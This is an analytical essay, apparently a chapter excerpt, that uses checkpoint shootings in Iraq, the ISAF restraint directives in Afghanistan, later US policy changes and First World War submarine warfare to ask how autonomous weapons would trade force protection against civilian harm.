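American forces in Iraq called their sequence of warnings "escalation of force". At a typical checkpoint it began with signs and barriers, followed by hand signals, lights or flares. Soldiers then fired a warning shot, then shot at the tyres or engine, and finally shot at the driver. Each step gives a harmless driver another chance to stop. It also helps soldiers distinguish harmless drivers, who usually obey a warning, from attackers, who usually do not.

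The sequence needs time and a driver who understands it. If each step takes two seconds, the soldiers can complete only three before the car reaches the barrier. A driver who does not see the sign in the dark may not understand the flare either, and one who mistakes the warning shot for an ambush may accelerate. The soldiers then learn little more from three ignored warnings than from one. An American commander in Afghanistan told Gaston that a soldier, following his rules, opened fire on a car that was speeding towards a checkpoint because a pregnant woman needed a hospital.

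The US military in Iraq did not track these shootings for the first three years of the war, according to Stars and Stripes' *US Seeks to Reduce Civilian Deaths at Iraq Checkpoints* (2006). Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, the second-ranking American general there, wanted to reduce them because he believed each one created more people who would shoot at his troops and plant bombs.

His reasoning has some statistical support. In *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, Felter and Shapiro (2017) report that the median incident in which coalition forces harmed Iraqi civilians led to about two more insurgent attacks in the average district over the next two weeks. Shooting a harmless driver is therefore militarily harmful as well as morally wrong, which raises C. Holding fire may save soldiers' lives overall, but the soldiers at the barrier take the risk, and the soldiers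 it saves may be on another road the following week.

Killings of civilians in checkpoint incidents fell after the military ordered better procedures, according to its own figures. Macdonald (2006) reported that troops killed an average of seven civilians a week in 2005, about 350 in the year, but four a week in January 2006 and one a week by June. If these figures are right, the army cut the killings by six-sevenths while still using human soldiers, who had their own lives to protect.

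Later figures cast some doubt on the improvement. Democracy Now!'s *429 Iraqis Killed, Wounded at U.S. Checkpoints in Past Year* (2007) reported the first official count, which showed casualties rising again as more American troops arrived. Islamweb's *Iraq files reveal checkpoint deaths* uses leaked military reports to put the number for the same year at 567, and disputes the fall to one death a week. Both totals include the wounded, so they cannot be compared directly with the earlier count of deaths.

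The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Iraq Hundreds of Civilians Gunned Down at Checkpoints* covers a longer period, from 2004 to 2009. The Bureau counted 13,963 incidents in the US war logs that happened at checkpoints or involved convoys. Most ended harmlessly, but 832 people died, including 681 civilians and 120 insurgents. The rest were Iraqi soldiers and police.

The formula from the checkpoint example gives a rough estimate of how soldiers weighed L against C in these deaths. Insurgents made up 15 per cent of the civilians and insurgents killed. If soldiers estimated p correctly and fired only above their threshold, that threshold was at most about 0.15, so L was at least 5.7 times C. The presence of four soldiers behind a barrier would explain much of this ratio if each soldier's life counted the same as the driver's, but less of it if the driver had his family in the car.

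The soldiers may instead have overestimated p. Inkstick's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints More Dangerous* presents research by Thomas Gregory on how the idea of hostile intent served to justify such shootings. The calculation also treats every death as the result of a deliberate shot, and the count may leave out bombers who blew themselves up before anyone fired. Whether the soldiers overestimated p still matters for a machine, because a robot's low price would make it wait longer but would not correct an inflated estimate.

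### Who should bear the risk?

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known argument for making soldiers accept more danger. His example, which Felter and Shapiro retell, comes from a British soldier's memoir of the First World War. British troops clearing a French town come to a house with a cellar, where German soldiers or a French family may be hiding. The safest course for the troops is to throw a grenade down the stairs without warning. If they shout first, a family can come out, but a German soldier can shoot the troops.

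Walzer held that they must shout. He thought soldiers must try to reduce the danger they create for civilians, even at some risk to themselves, and not merely avoid intending to kill them. But he did not require them to take risks so great that the operation would almost certainly fail.

In his memoir, Frank Richards described how close even careful soldiers came to killing a family. His party had shouted into a cellar, heard nothing and was about to throw its grenades when a young woman called out. She and her relatives had been too frightened to answer. Many lawyers would have accepted a rule that requires one warning, but the soldiers had already given one, and their grenades would have killed the whole family.

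In 2005 Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher who had helped write his army's code of ethics, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, defended a different order of priority in *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror*. They argued that a state's first duty is to its own civilians, then to foreign civilians in places under its effective control, then to its own soldiers, and last to foreign civilians in places it does not control. A soldier, they argued, is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and the state needs a compelling reason to endanger him. In their view, terrorists who choose to fight from among civilians in territory the state does not control are responsible for the danger to those civilians. Soldiers should still reduce harm to those civilians, but not by accepting more danger.

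Avishai Margalit and Walzer replied in *The New York Review of Books* in 2009 that this ranking weakens the distinction between combatants and civilians, on which every limit on war depends. They imagined Hezbollah fighters seizing an Israeli kibbutz near the Lebanese border. In one version the civilians trapped inside are Israelis, and in another they are villagers from southern Lebanon. Margalit and Walzer held that Israeli soldiers must take the same care and the same risks in both cases. Kasher and Yadlin answered that a state owes more to its own citizens, including the soldiers it sends to fight.

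David Luban, a philosopher and law professor at Georgetown University, returned to the dispute in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* in 2011. He separated how much risk soldiers should take from whether the civilians' nationality matters, and argued that nationality does not matter. A strong reason for that view is that rescuing people is different from endangering them. A father may pull his own child from a river before a stranger's, but he may not drive through a crowd of strangers to get his child to hospital. A soldier with a grenade is endangering the people in the cellar, so his duties to his comrades do not settle how much danger he may impose on others.

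That reply seems right about the cellar, but it leaves open how much risk soldiers must accept. The two sides also don't disagree about every case. An army may well have effective control of a checkpoint in a town it occupies, and Kasher and Yadlin's own ranking would then put the driver's safety above the soldiers'.

### When nobody is aboard

A robot alone at the top of the cellar stairs can shout, wait, shout again and go down to look, and if a German soldier shoots it, nobody dies. Kasher and Yadlin would spare a state's own soldiers this risk because they are citizens whom the state has put in danger, which is not true of a robot. Walzer's demand also becomes much easier to meet.

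Some invented weights show where the dispute still matters, though neither side used numbers like these. Suppose that C is still 100 and the cheap robot still 5, and that an attacker would destroy everything beside the barrier. The table gives the firing threshold when a soldier's life counts twice as much as a foreign civilian's, the same, or half as much.

| Weight of a soldier's life | One soldier alone | Robot alone | Robot beside one soldier |
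|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a civilian's | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| The same | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Half a civilian's | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

For the robot alone, the moral disagreement makes no difference to the threshold. With one soldier beside it, the disagreement returns almost in full.

A robot working alone should also be subject to stricter duties of care. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, as Felter and Shapiro summarise it, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilians. A commander can argue that a closer look is not feasible if it would probably kill a soldier, but he will find that harder to argue if he would lose only a robot.

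An officer can still appeal to the mission to justify force. Walzer accepted that soldiers need not take risks that would doom an operation, and a checkpoint whose robots are destroyed one after another will eventually have no guard. The American definition of a hostile act supports this argument because it includes force that impedes a mission, whether or not anyone is in danger. The officer could try to apply that definition to a driver who rams an unattended sentry robot, although it is debatable whether the Standing Rules cover uncrewed craft.

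Corn's wording would rule out that argument, since nobody faces death or injury when a car hits a robot. The French standard would have a similar effect, at least for self-defence, because it permits the defence of life. An army that wanted to preserve the restraint margin could adopt a rule like these that lets a machine fire to protect people but never to protect itself.

The effect of such a rule would depend on how near the people have to be. American rules on self-defence already cover other US forces "in the vicinity", and Gaston found that for aircraft this could mean a large area. In March 2016 a US strike on a training camp in Somalia killed an estimated 150 alleged fighters. The United States justified it as self-defence against an imminent attack on African Union troops working with American forces. If a robot's orders allowed the same reading, it could fire in defence of people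 who were out of sight.

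## The Afghanistan directives and what followed them

In July 2009 the American general commanding the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan, ordered his troops to accept more danger so that they would kill fewer civilians. This is the best-documented case of an army giving up some force protection for restraint. ISAF kept count of the civilians it killed and wounded. Its soldiers complained loudly, and the next two commanders revised the order and published parts of their versions.

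### McChrystal's directive

Attacks in Afghanistan were between 21 and 78 per cent more frequent in the first five months of 2009 than a year earlier, depending on the region, Felter and Shapiro report. International forces had reportedly killed 828 Afghan civilians in 2008, 39 per cent of all civilian deaths in the war that year. That figure comes from an article by General David Petraeus and Christopher Kolenda, reprinted in the International Committee of the Red Cross teaching case *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*. On 4 May 2009, aircraft supporting troops in a firefight in Farah province killed many civilians.

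That month the US Secretary of Defense called for ISAF's commander to resign and chose Stanley McChrystal to replace him. From 2004 to 2008 McChrystal had led the special operations command that hunted insurgent leaders in Iraq, and he was not known for caution.

He issued his Tactical Directive on 2 July. Most of the detail is secret, but ISAF released the main provisions. Troops could use air strikes, artillery and mortars against residential compounds only under a few narrow conditions. Afghan forces were to lead the way into any Afghan house, and ISAF troops could not enter or fire on a mosque except in self-defence. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009), an official account, gives the example of Taliban fighters who take cover in a compound during a firefight. The troops could pull back and wait them out instead of calling for aircraft.

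McChrystal admitted that this kind of discipline "entails risks to our troops", but argued that excessive force would create far greater risks by turning Afghans against the coalition. He mentioned law and morality, but his main reason was strategic. He thought ISAF could defeat itself by losing the population, even though the Taliban could not defeat it in battle. He still allowed commanders to protect their soldiers' lives in self-defence if they had no other effective option.

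ISAF called the new attitude "courageous restraint". Nick Carter, the British major general commanding in southern Afghanistan, wanted to award a medal for it, but the idea never won wide support. Felter and Shapiro's best example comes from Garmsir district in January 2010, when a crowd that had heard that Americans had defaced a Koran threw rocks and bricks at a line of US Marines and concussed several of them. The Marines did not escalate, although the rules of engagement allowed it, and the crowd went home after learning that the Taliban had invented the story. Over the following months, the battalion was among the most successful in the country at finding buried bombs, largely because local people told it where they were. The restraint may have earned those tips, although such a disciplined battalion probably had other strengths that could also explain its success.

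### The casualty figures

Before the directive, ISAF killed or wounded about 40 civilians per 1,000 combat incidents. Afterwards it killed or wounded about 20. In the year after McChrystal's orders, civilian casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan government forces fell by 28 per cent, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third.

Shootings of drivers fell too. *Recounting the Dead*, a study of civilian casualties caused by ISAF, reports that casualties from "escalation of force" incidents dropped by half after the coalition issued new orders on how to deal with oncoming vehicles. Like the earlier fall at checkpoints in Iraq, this suggests that soldiers can substantially raise their threshold for firing when their commanders insist on it.

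The figures have several weaknesses. ISAF recorded the incidents itself, and the fall began in late May, more than a month before McChrystal signed the directive. Felter and Shapiro credit the command's new emphasis on civilian deaths, and they may be right, but the Farah strike could have made units more careful whoever was in charge. Felter had also led the ISAF advisory team that promoted restraint to the troops. Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis, who studied the problem for the US military in 2011, found that the directives worked less well than they should have, according to Type Investigations (2013).

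Felter and Shapiro themselves raise a more serious difficulty, which is that the restrictions protected Taliban fighters as well as civilians, and the Taliban caused most of the civilian deaths. Total civilian deaths rose sharply during the year of courageous restraint, and Felter and Shapiro think the restrictions probably contributed.

On Felter and Shapiro's figures, the benefit to civilians would disappear if fighters who escaped air strikes raised the number of incidents by just 12 per cent. Insurgents caused about 0.15 civilian casualties per incident throughout the period. Adding ISAF's share gives 190 casualties per 1,000 incidents before the directive and 170 after it. Felter and Shapiro do not estimate how many incidents the restrictions caused, which would be hard because attacks were already increasing quickly before McChrystal arrived.

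A cautious robot could do the same kind of harm, since the next victims of the attackers it lets through may be civilians.

### Retaliation and tips

McChrystal's strategic argument depends on Afghans punishing the side that hurts them. Several studies, most by an overlapping group of political scientists and economists, have tested whether civilians do this.

Insurgent attacks in Iraq rose after the coalition harmed civilians, but Luke Condra and Shapiro found that they fell after insurgents harmed civilians. In Afghanistan, ISAF's advisory team reported in April 2010 that attacks on the coalition stayed higher for fourteen weeks after it killed civilians. Attacks also rose after the Taliban killed civilians, though by much less. McChrystal recalled that this finding affected him because it meant that violence made an area less secure no matter who was responsible.

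One explanation is that people stop passing on information. Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, obtained declassified weekly counts of the tips that Iraqis gave to Iraqi and coalition forces in 13 provinces over 60 weeks in 2007 and 2008. They compared tips within each province from week to week. Whether a stray bullet hits a bystander is partly luck, so a change in tips after civilian casualties is more likely to be a reaction to them than the result of one province being friendlier than another.

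Each additional civilian casualty caused by the coalition led to about 0.8 fewer tips the following week, and each one caused by insurgents led to about 0.5 more. These numbers are small, but a single tip often led to a raid that captured weapons or a prominent insurgent. Casualties caused by the coalition seem to have affected the number of tips more than those caused by insurgents, although in the main analysis that difference could be chance. *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, by Wright, Condra and colleagues, found that civilians in Afghanistan gave security forces more intelligence after insurgents had harmed them.

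The effect probably depends on the kind of war. Shaver and Shapiro cite a 2009 study of Chechnya that found evidence in the other direction. Felter and Shapiro say that in a conventional war between states, civilian deaths do little to stop an army from massing its firepower and taking ground. Arkin proposes using robots first in high-intensity wars between states, where an army would still have moral and legal reasons for restraint but much less of McChrystal's strategic reason.

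### The soldiers' complaints

Restraint harmed soldiers long before they saw any benefit from it. A US Army Ranger commander described a raid on which men in a two-storey compound opened fire and seriously wounded a Ranger. The platoon's weapons could not get through the walls, so it asked for permission to have an Apache helicopter fire a missile. Headquarters refused and told the platoon to withdraw. The commander said missions like this were the hardest to explain to his men.

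The Christian Science Monitor's *Afghanistan war* retells another soldier's complaint, which the columnist George Will published in June 2010. Taliban fighters were mortaring the soldier's position at night. His side wanted to fire an illumination round, a flare that floats down on a small parachute, but an officer refused because it might cause collateral damage. In Sangin, a British sergeant or warrant officer agreed that earlier operations had killed too many civilians, but complained that his men could not shoot back at people shooting at them.

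Officers under McChrystal had reasons to be stricter than he was. Another Ranger commander said his men obeyed the directive largely because they feared getting their unit into trouble with ISAF's leadership. An American officer who loses soldiers may have to justify holding fire, but in Afghanistan in 2010 he was at least as likely to have to justify a civilian's death. Each level of command could add some caution to protect itself, which would leave a platoon with much tighter rules than the ones McChrystal had signed.

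The complaints went up the chain of command, and some reached members of Congress. McChrystal lost his post in June 2010, after *Rolling Stone* quoted his staff disparaging American political leaders. Senators asked his successor, Petraeus, during his confirmation hearing to deal with the problem.

It is harder to establish whether the rules led to more deaths among soldiers. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* looks at troop deaths in ground engagements, where troops would have been most likely to want an air strike. The adjusted death rate was 7 per cent lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first directive, while ISAF killed 69 per cent fewer civilians by 2012. Petraeus and Kolenda report that from 2010 to 2012 the civilian casualties ISAF caused fell by 41 per cent and American losses in ground engagements fell by 22 per cent.

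These figures make it unlikely that restraint caused a large and lasting increase in deaths. But comparing 2006 with 2012 leaves out the first year of McChrystal's directive, when the complaints were loudest, and the other comparison starts as that year was ending. One author is also the general who ran the campaign. Most of ISAF's casualties came from roadside bombs, and air strikes are little use against those, so the rules could have made firefights more dangerous without much effect on the total.

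### Petraeus's revision

Petraeus issued his own directive on 1 August 2010, and press reports disagreed about whether it tightened or relaxed the rules. Time (2010) reported that he had tightened them by extending the ban on air strikes and artillery from village compounds to all buildings, as well as to hillsides and lines of trees where troops could not tell who was there. According to the Christian Science Monitor, he had relaxed them slightly and put more emphasis on lethal force.

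The released text, in ISAF (2010), supports both accounts, because Petraeus tightened some rules and loosened others. Its rules for ordinary strikes are stricter than those of 2009. McChrystal had told commanders to limit strikes on homes and other places where civilian casualties were likely, and to weigh the gain against the harm. Petraeus required the commander approving a strike to determine that no civilians were present. A commander who could not tell was barred from striking, except in two undisclosed situations that concerned risk to ISAF or Afghan troops. The same check was required even for ruined buildings that looked uninhabitable.

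Petraeus put more emphasis on protecting troops in danger. He called it a moral imperative both to protect civilians and to use every available means to protect soldiers who were "in a tough spot". Felter and Shapiro read this as an attempt to shift the balance of risk back in the soldiers' favour. However, the sentence preserving self-defence is almost the same as McChrystal's, including the condition that no other option is available. The clearest concession to the soldiers was that subordinate commanders could not make the rules stricter without Petraeus's approval. He later wrote that he had found the directives "generally sound" and that subordinates' additions had increased the risk to troops and made them miss chances to attack the enemy.

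How the revision affected a soldier probably depended on his officers. The new rules may have been tighter for soldiers whose officers had added nothing to McChrystal's, but they were looser for those whose officers had forbidden illumination rounds. Because the two exceptions are secret, it isn't possible to say which effect was larger across the whole force.

General John Allen, who took over from Petraeus in 2011, issued another version that November. The released parts, in ISAF (2011), set a goal of eliminating civilian casualties caused by ISAF. Troops were to presume that every Afghan was a civilian and every compound a civilian building until it was apparent otherwise.

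| Released provisions | McChrystal, July 2009 | Petraeus, August 2010 | Allen, November 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes and artillery | On homes, only under narrow conditions | Only if the commander determines that no civilians are present, with two exceptions | Force must be necessary, proportionate and precise |
| If it is unclear who is there | Weigh the gain against the cost of civilian casualties | Do not strike, unless an exception applies | Presume that civilians are there |
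| Self-defence | Remains, if no other option would work | Remains, on the same condition | Remains, for every person and unit |
| Stricter local rules | No provision | Only with Petraeus's approval | No provision |

Under Allen's presumption, soldiers start with a low estimate of p, the probability that a person is hostile, and raise it only on evidence. This is different from raising the firing threshold. The presumption could have helped at the checkpoints in Iraq if soldiers there were overestimating p. A programmer could give a robot the same instruction, but would have to choose a number for the starting estimate.

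Although soldiers' lives were at stake and their complaints reached the Senate, the revision was modest and kept the main restrictions. Those who wanted looser rules faced opposition from commanders who believed that restraint was necessary to win. Civilian casualties continued to fall. By the United Nations' count, air operations by Western forces caused 42 per cent fewer civilian casualties in 2012 than in 2011. In February 2013, after a strike killed ten civilians, President Hamid Karzai barred Afghan forces from requesting air strikes in residential areas, and ISAF's commander supported him.

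### Looser rules for air strikes from 2017

By 2017 most of the foreign troops had gone home, and those who remained mainly trained and advised Afghan forces. American aircraft could generally strike only Taliban fighters who were close to Afghan troops or their American advisers. In October Jim Mattis, the Secretary of Defense, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had removed this proximity requirement. Military Times' *Mattis reveals new rules of engagement* (2017) quotes him explaining that such restrictions had kept the military from using its air power fully.

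The number of civilians killed each year by international air strikes rose by about 330 per cent between 2016 and 2019, according to Brown University's Costs of War project (*With Relaxed Restrictions, More Civilians Died in Air Strikes in Afghanistan*, The Diplomat, 2020). The project blamed the relaxed rules. The US military rejected the report as one-sided and said that it relied on disputed data and ignored the civilians killed by the Taliban (Gul, *US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties*, 2020).

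The Taliban's killings are irrelevant to whether American strikes became deadlier. The objection to the data is more relevant, because the US military and outside groups often disagree about who was a civilian, but only a very large error could explain a number more than four times as high. If the new rules allowed four times as many strikes, civilian deaths could quadruple without pilots becoming more careless.

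Mattis removed the requirement that tied air strikes to the protection of friendly troops, which allowed aircraft to attack Taliban fighters who were not near those troops. Soldiers' complaints about their own safety had led to the 2010 revision, but Mattis justified his change by pointing to targets the military was missing.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In August 2022 the Department of Defense adopted a plan with 133 actions to reduce harm to civilians. It hired specialists for its regional headquarters and opened a research and training centre, which Congress required by law. Some of the specialists acted as a "red team", challenging proposed strikes. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), although slow hiring and weak oversight had delayed the work.

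Pete Hegseth, who became Secretary of Defense in January 2025, wanted to cut the civilian-protection programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) describes a poll in which he offered his top commanders three options: keep the programme with 65 per cent fewer staff, keep a small office in Washington, or close it. Nine commanders chose the first option, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would make its forces more likely to misidentify targets, but the Army's civilian leadership called the programme redundant.

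Hegseth cut the War Department's civilian protection staff from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command asked to keep at least nine of its sixteen specialists but kept only one. The department also stopped funding a shared database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

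Hegseth later told a gathering of generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to more than a dozen current and former national security staff, the administration had let lower-ranking officials authorise lethal force and had widened the categories of target. Text from McChrystal's and Petraeus's directives was released, but no text of these changes has been, so it is uncertain how far they depart from the earlier rules.

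CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in its 2025 operations, a count that excludes its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Most died in two strikes in Yemen. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 100 children. According to early accounts of the military's investigation, outdated intelligence was to blame.

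Specialists who map where civilians live might have caught that mistake, but it is impossible to know. If intelligence wrongly identifies a school as a military target, p, the estimated probability that the target is military, is close to 1, and even a very high firing threshold will not prevent the strike. A machine working from the same target list would have made the same mistake, however high its designers had set the threshold.

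Congress and the commanders have opposed the cuts. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader that they broke the law (Army Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*). In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, with the commanders' support, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff. But when Western governments met at NATO headquarters that September to discuss protecting civilians, the United States, which had co-founded the group, sent no delegation (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

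In 2010, soldiers under fire wanted fewer restrictions, while their generals defended restraint. In 2025, most of the pressure against restraint came from a civilian politician in Washington who was in no danger. Military officials told the inspector general that his cuts would increase the risk to American personnel.

### Who would complain on behalf of a robot?

The complaint about the Apache came from Rangers who had watched a friend get hurt. Similar complaints reached Congress, and Petraeus changed the rules. If an attacker destroys a robot that was waiting for more certainty, there is no family to notify and no injured soldier whose friends might complain to Congress. An uncrewed force therefore has a real advantage, because it avoids the pressure that did most to change the rules in 2010.

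Other pressures, such as missed opportunities to attack, could take its place. Mattis removed the proximity requirement so that aircraft could attack more targets, and Petraeus cited missed chances to engage the enemy as one reason for banning extra restrictions. The commander of an uncrewed force would have the same reason to want looser rules, even if he never lost a soldier.

Money is another source of pressure on restraint, though Afghanistan offers little evidence about it because the argument there was over lives. If robots are expensive or slow to build, someone will have to account for each one lost, and a threshold for using force that looked reasonable in peacetime may start to look wasteful.

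When a weapon has no crew, the soldiers who depend on it are the most likely to object to limits on its fire. The Rangers would have had the same complaint if nobody had been aboard the Apache. Afghan troops who relied on American firepower were also disappointed when American units held it back. McChrystal's tightest restrictions applied to air strikes and artillery, whose crews were usually much safer than the infantry asking for help. A robot that supports infantry would be in a similar position, and the infantry would care about its firing threshold.

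Middle-ranking officers made McChrystal's rules stricter than he had written them because they feared being blamed for civilian deaths. Robots would also lack this extra caution, since software applies the threshold it is given. If headquarters lowered that threshold, every robot would change at the next update.

Part of McChrystal's argument would also weaken. He told his soldiers that restraint would make them safer in the long run, because killing civilians provokes attacks. If an army cares about a dead civilian driver only because of the retaliation that follows, and it loses a quarter of a crew on average to that retaliation, C is 25. If it loses a whole crew when it lets a bomber through, L is 100, and the threshold is 0.20. If the army replaces every crew with a robot worth 5, L falls to 5 and C to 1.25, so the threshold is still 0.20. The restraint margin is zero because the robots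 reduce the loss from retaliation in the same proportion as the loss from a bomber.

The margin therefore exists only if the army takes into account something whose loss matters no less when robots replace its soldiers. Examples are the driver's life and the support of the population, which McChrystal thought would decide the war.

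## How opponents exploited restraint in submarines and landmines

In Afghanistan, Taliban fighters exploited ISAF's rules of engagement by firing and then dropping their weapons, yet ISAF's commanders kept most of their restrictions. Submarines and landmines seem to show the opposite. German submarine crews in the First World War stopped warning merchant ships after some of those ships had ambushed them, and mine designers added devices that kill people who try to clear the mines. Landmines are more like autonomous weapons than those submarines were, because a mine has no crew to save.

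### The prize rules

The prize rules required a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it for contraband (roughly, goods of military use) and provide for the crew's survival before sinking it. The warship could open fire without these steps only if the merchant ship resisted or kept refusing to stop. A submarine therefore had to surface, signal, and wait while the sailors climbed into their lifeboats.

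A large cruiser risked little by doing this, but a submarine gave up its best protection, concealment. 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare*, an encyclopedia article by the historian Mark Karau, describes the early German boats as fragile on the surface and slow when submerged. Even a lightly armed merchant ship could outgun them.

Captains still had a practical reason to surface. A boat carried only 8 to 12 torpedoes (Coder, 2000, *Q-Ships of the Great War*), and a captain could save them for better targets by sinking small ships with his deck gun. As long as merchant ships were defenceless, he gave up little by following the rules.

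The British made it dangerous. They put guns on merchant ships, flew the flags of neutral countries, and sent out decoys.

### The decoy ships

In November 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, ordered a small steamer with two hidden guns to trap a submarine that was sinking ships off Le Havre. The navy later called such decoys Q-ships. When a submarine opened fire, part of the Q-ship's crew rushed to the lifeboats in a rehearsed panic, sometimes leaving behind a stoker who yelled for rescue, while the gunners stayed hidden. Once the submarine came close, the captain raised the navy's flag, the false deck fittings fell away and the guns fired.

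Q-ships, armed vessels disguised as merchant ships, could lure submarines close because German captains usually let a crew leave before sinking their ship. In July 1915, U-36 was about to board a Danish steamer when it saw a more attractive target, the collier *Prince Charles*, and gave chase. The submarine fired from about 600 yards, then stopped and turned side-on while the collier's "panic party", sailors pretending to abandon ship, took to the boats. The *Prince Charles* then sank U-36 from 300 yards, the first success for a Q-ship working alone.

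A month later, U-27 was shelling a British freighter whose crew had already left when the *Baralong* approached under an American flag, signalling that she was coming to save lives. The *Baralong* sank U-27, and her men then shot the submarine's survivors, some in the water and others aboard the freighter. American mule handlers from the freighter described the killings, and US newspapers published their accounts. German submariners now knew that a ship flying a neutral flag might be armed and that surrendering might not save them.

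Submarine captains adapted to Q-ships, which were armed vessels disguised as merchant ships. Some circled a ship underwater and studied it through the periscope for hinged panels. Others approached from dead ahead or astern, where the hidden guns could not easily reach them, and many fired a torpedo without warning. By 1917 some Q-ship captains were steering into the path of torpedoes on purpose, with timber in the hold to keep the ship afloat, hoping the submarine would surface to finish sinking it. Submarines sank sixteen Q-ships that year, most without warning.

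Coder counts more than 200 British decoy ships, known as Q-ships, and more than 70 duels with submarines, in which the British sank fewer than 14 submarines and lost about 27 Q-ships. Other counts of Q-ships and their losses are much higher. Germany lost 229 submarines in the whole war, according to 1914-1918-online, so Q-ships sank at most about 6 per cent of them. German submarines sank 6,394 ships.

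As a rough estimate, if German captains stopped half of those 6,394 ships on the surface, and all 70 duels began with such a stop, then about one stop in 46 involved a decoy and about one in 230 ended with the decoy sinking the submarine. A captain who stopped 20 ships would face about an 8 per cent risk of being sunk by a decoy. He could avoid that risk by torpedoing every ship on sight, but for each decoy he would then attack about 45 genuine merchant ships without giving their crews a chance to leave.

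### Did the decoys end the restraint?

On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in which its submarines could sink ships without warning. 1914-1918-online presents this first "unrestricted" campaign as a response to armed merchant ships, decoys and false flags, with the British blockade of Germany as the justification. The guns and flags may have mattered, but the decoys can't have contributed much. Churchill had ordered the first one only ten weeks earlier, and no decoy sank a submarine until that June.

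Germany then became more restrained while the decoys were having their greatest success. On 7 May 1915 a submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,200 civilians, and the United States protested strongly. Germany first tried to exempt passenger liners and hospital ships. In September, weeks after losing U-36 and U-27, it ended the campaign and moved submarines to the Mediterranean, where few American ships sailed. Germany evidently feared war with a powerful neutral more than it feared Q-ships.

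Germany's decision to resume unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 is better documented. In *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, a top-secret memorandum to Field Marshal Hindenburg, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff (1916) argued that Germany could force Britain to sue for peace within five months, because the world harvest had been poor and Britain depended on imported grain. He reckoned that submarines freed from the rules could sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and frighten away two-fifths of the neutral ships, leaving Britain with about 39 per cent of its sea traffic. Submarines following the rules were sinking about 400,000 tons a month, which would remove only 18 per cent.

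He did not mention decoys. He discussed armed merchant ships only to reject a compromise that would have let submarines sink only those ships without warning. He thought this would merely make up for the losses he expected as more merchant ships were armed. He also considered "panic and horror" indispensable, and a submarine that warned its victims and waited for them to leave would cause much less of it.

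*Fathoming Under the Sea*, an article on the law of submarine warfare, instead describes Germany's resumption of the campaign as retaliation for false flags and armed merchant ships. The memorandum is better evidence of the motive, because Holtzendorff was writing in secret to a colleague who needed no legal excuse. But his calculations do reflect British countermeasures, which had made obeying the rules less rewarding for Germany, though not intolerable. The 400,000 tons a month was what submarines could sink when many of their targets were armed, and he expected the figure to fall.

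He was right about the tonnage, as submarines sank an average of about 650,000 tons of shipping a month from February to June 1917. Britain did not surrender, because it gathered its merchant ships into escorted convoys, and in April the United States declared war on Germany.

The decoys therefore explain very little of Germany's policy. They probably explain more of what individual captains did, since a captain who had heard about the *Baralong* could fire a torpedo from underwater without waiting for Berlin to change the rules. Historians disagree about whether the Q-ships did more harm than good. Some cited by Coder think they did, because Germany used them as an excuse for harsher attacks. However, those attacks also had a drawback for the Germans, since boats that used up their torpedoes had to go home earlier.

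### The 1936 London Protocol

Governments tried to restore the old rules after the war. In London on 6 November 1936, the United States, France, Britain, Italy and Japan confirmed that submarines had to follow the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. According to the text quoted in *Submarine and Place of Safety*, lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was suitable and land or another ship was near.

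A submarine has no room for a freighter's crew, so in the open ocean its captain could seldom comply with the protocol. The protocol still required submarines to expose themselves but did nothing to stop merchant ships from carrying guns, so the danger was no lower than before.

The rules bound 48 nations, including Germany, but navies "consistently violated" them in the Second World War, according to Hoffman's *Legal Aspects of Submarine Warfare*. On the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning. Its captain said he had mistaken her for an armed merchant cruiser. According to Sanger's account of the sinking, the captain went on to sink two more ships while scrupulously following the rules. Within about three months, Germany ordered its submarine captains to rescue nobody and to concern themselves only with their own boat's safety and their next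 success.

In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated the protocol, as CIMSEC's *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* recounts. It sentenced him to ten years in prison but did not base the sentence on those breaches, partly because American submarines had waged the same kind of war against Japan. The protocol is still in force and has 53 parties, according to the legal database entry *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936).

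### How mines came to protect themselves

An anti-vehicle mine normally explodes only under something as heavy as a vehicle, so a person can walk over it unharmed. This is a crude form of restraint, although the designers mainly wanted to save the explosive for a tank. The high trigger weight also lets an enemy soldier find the mine, dig it up and carry it away.

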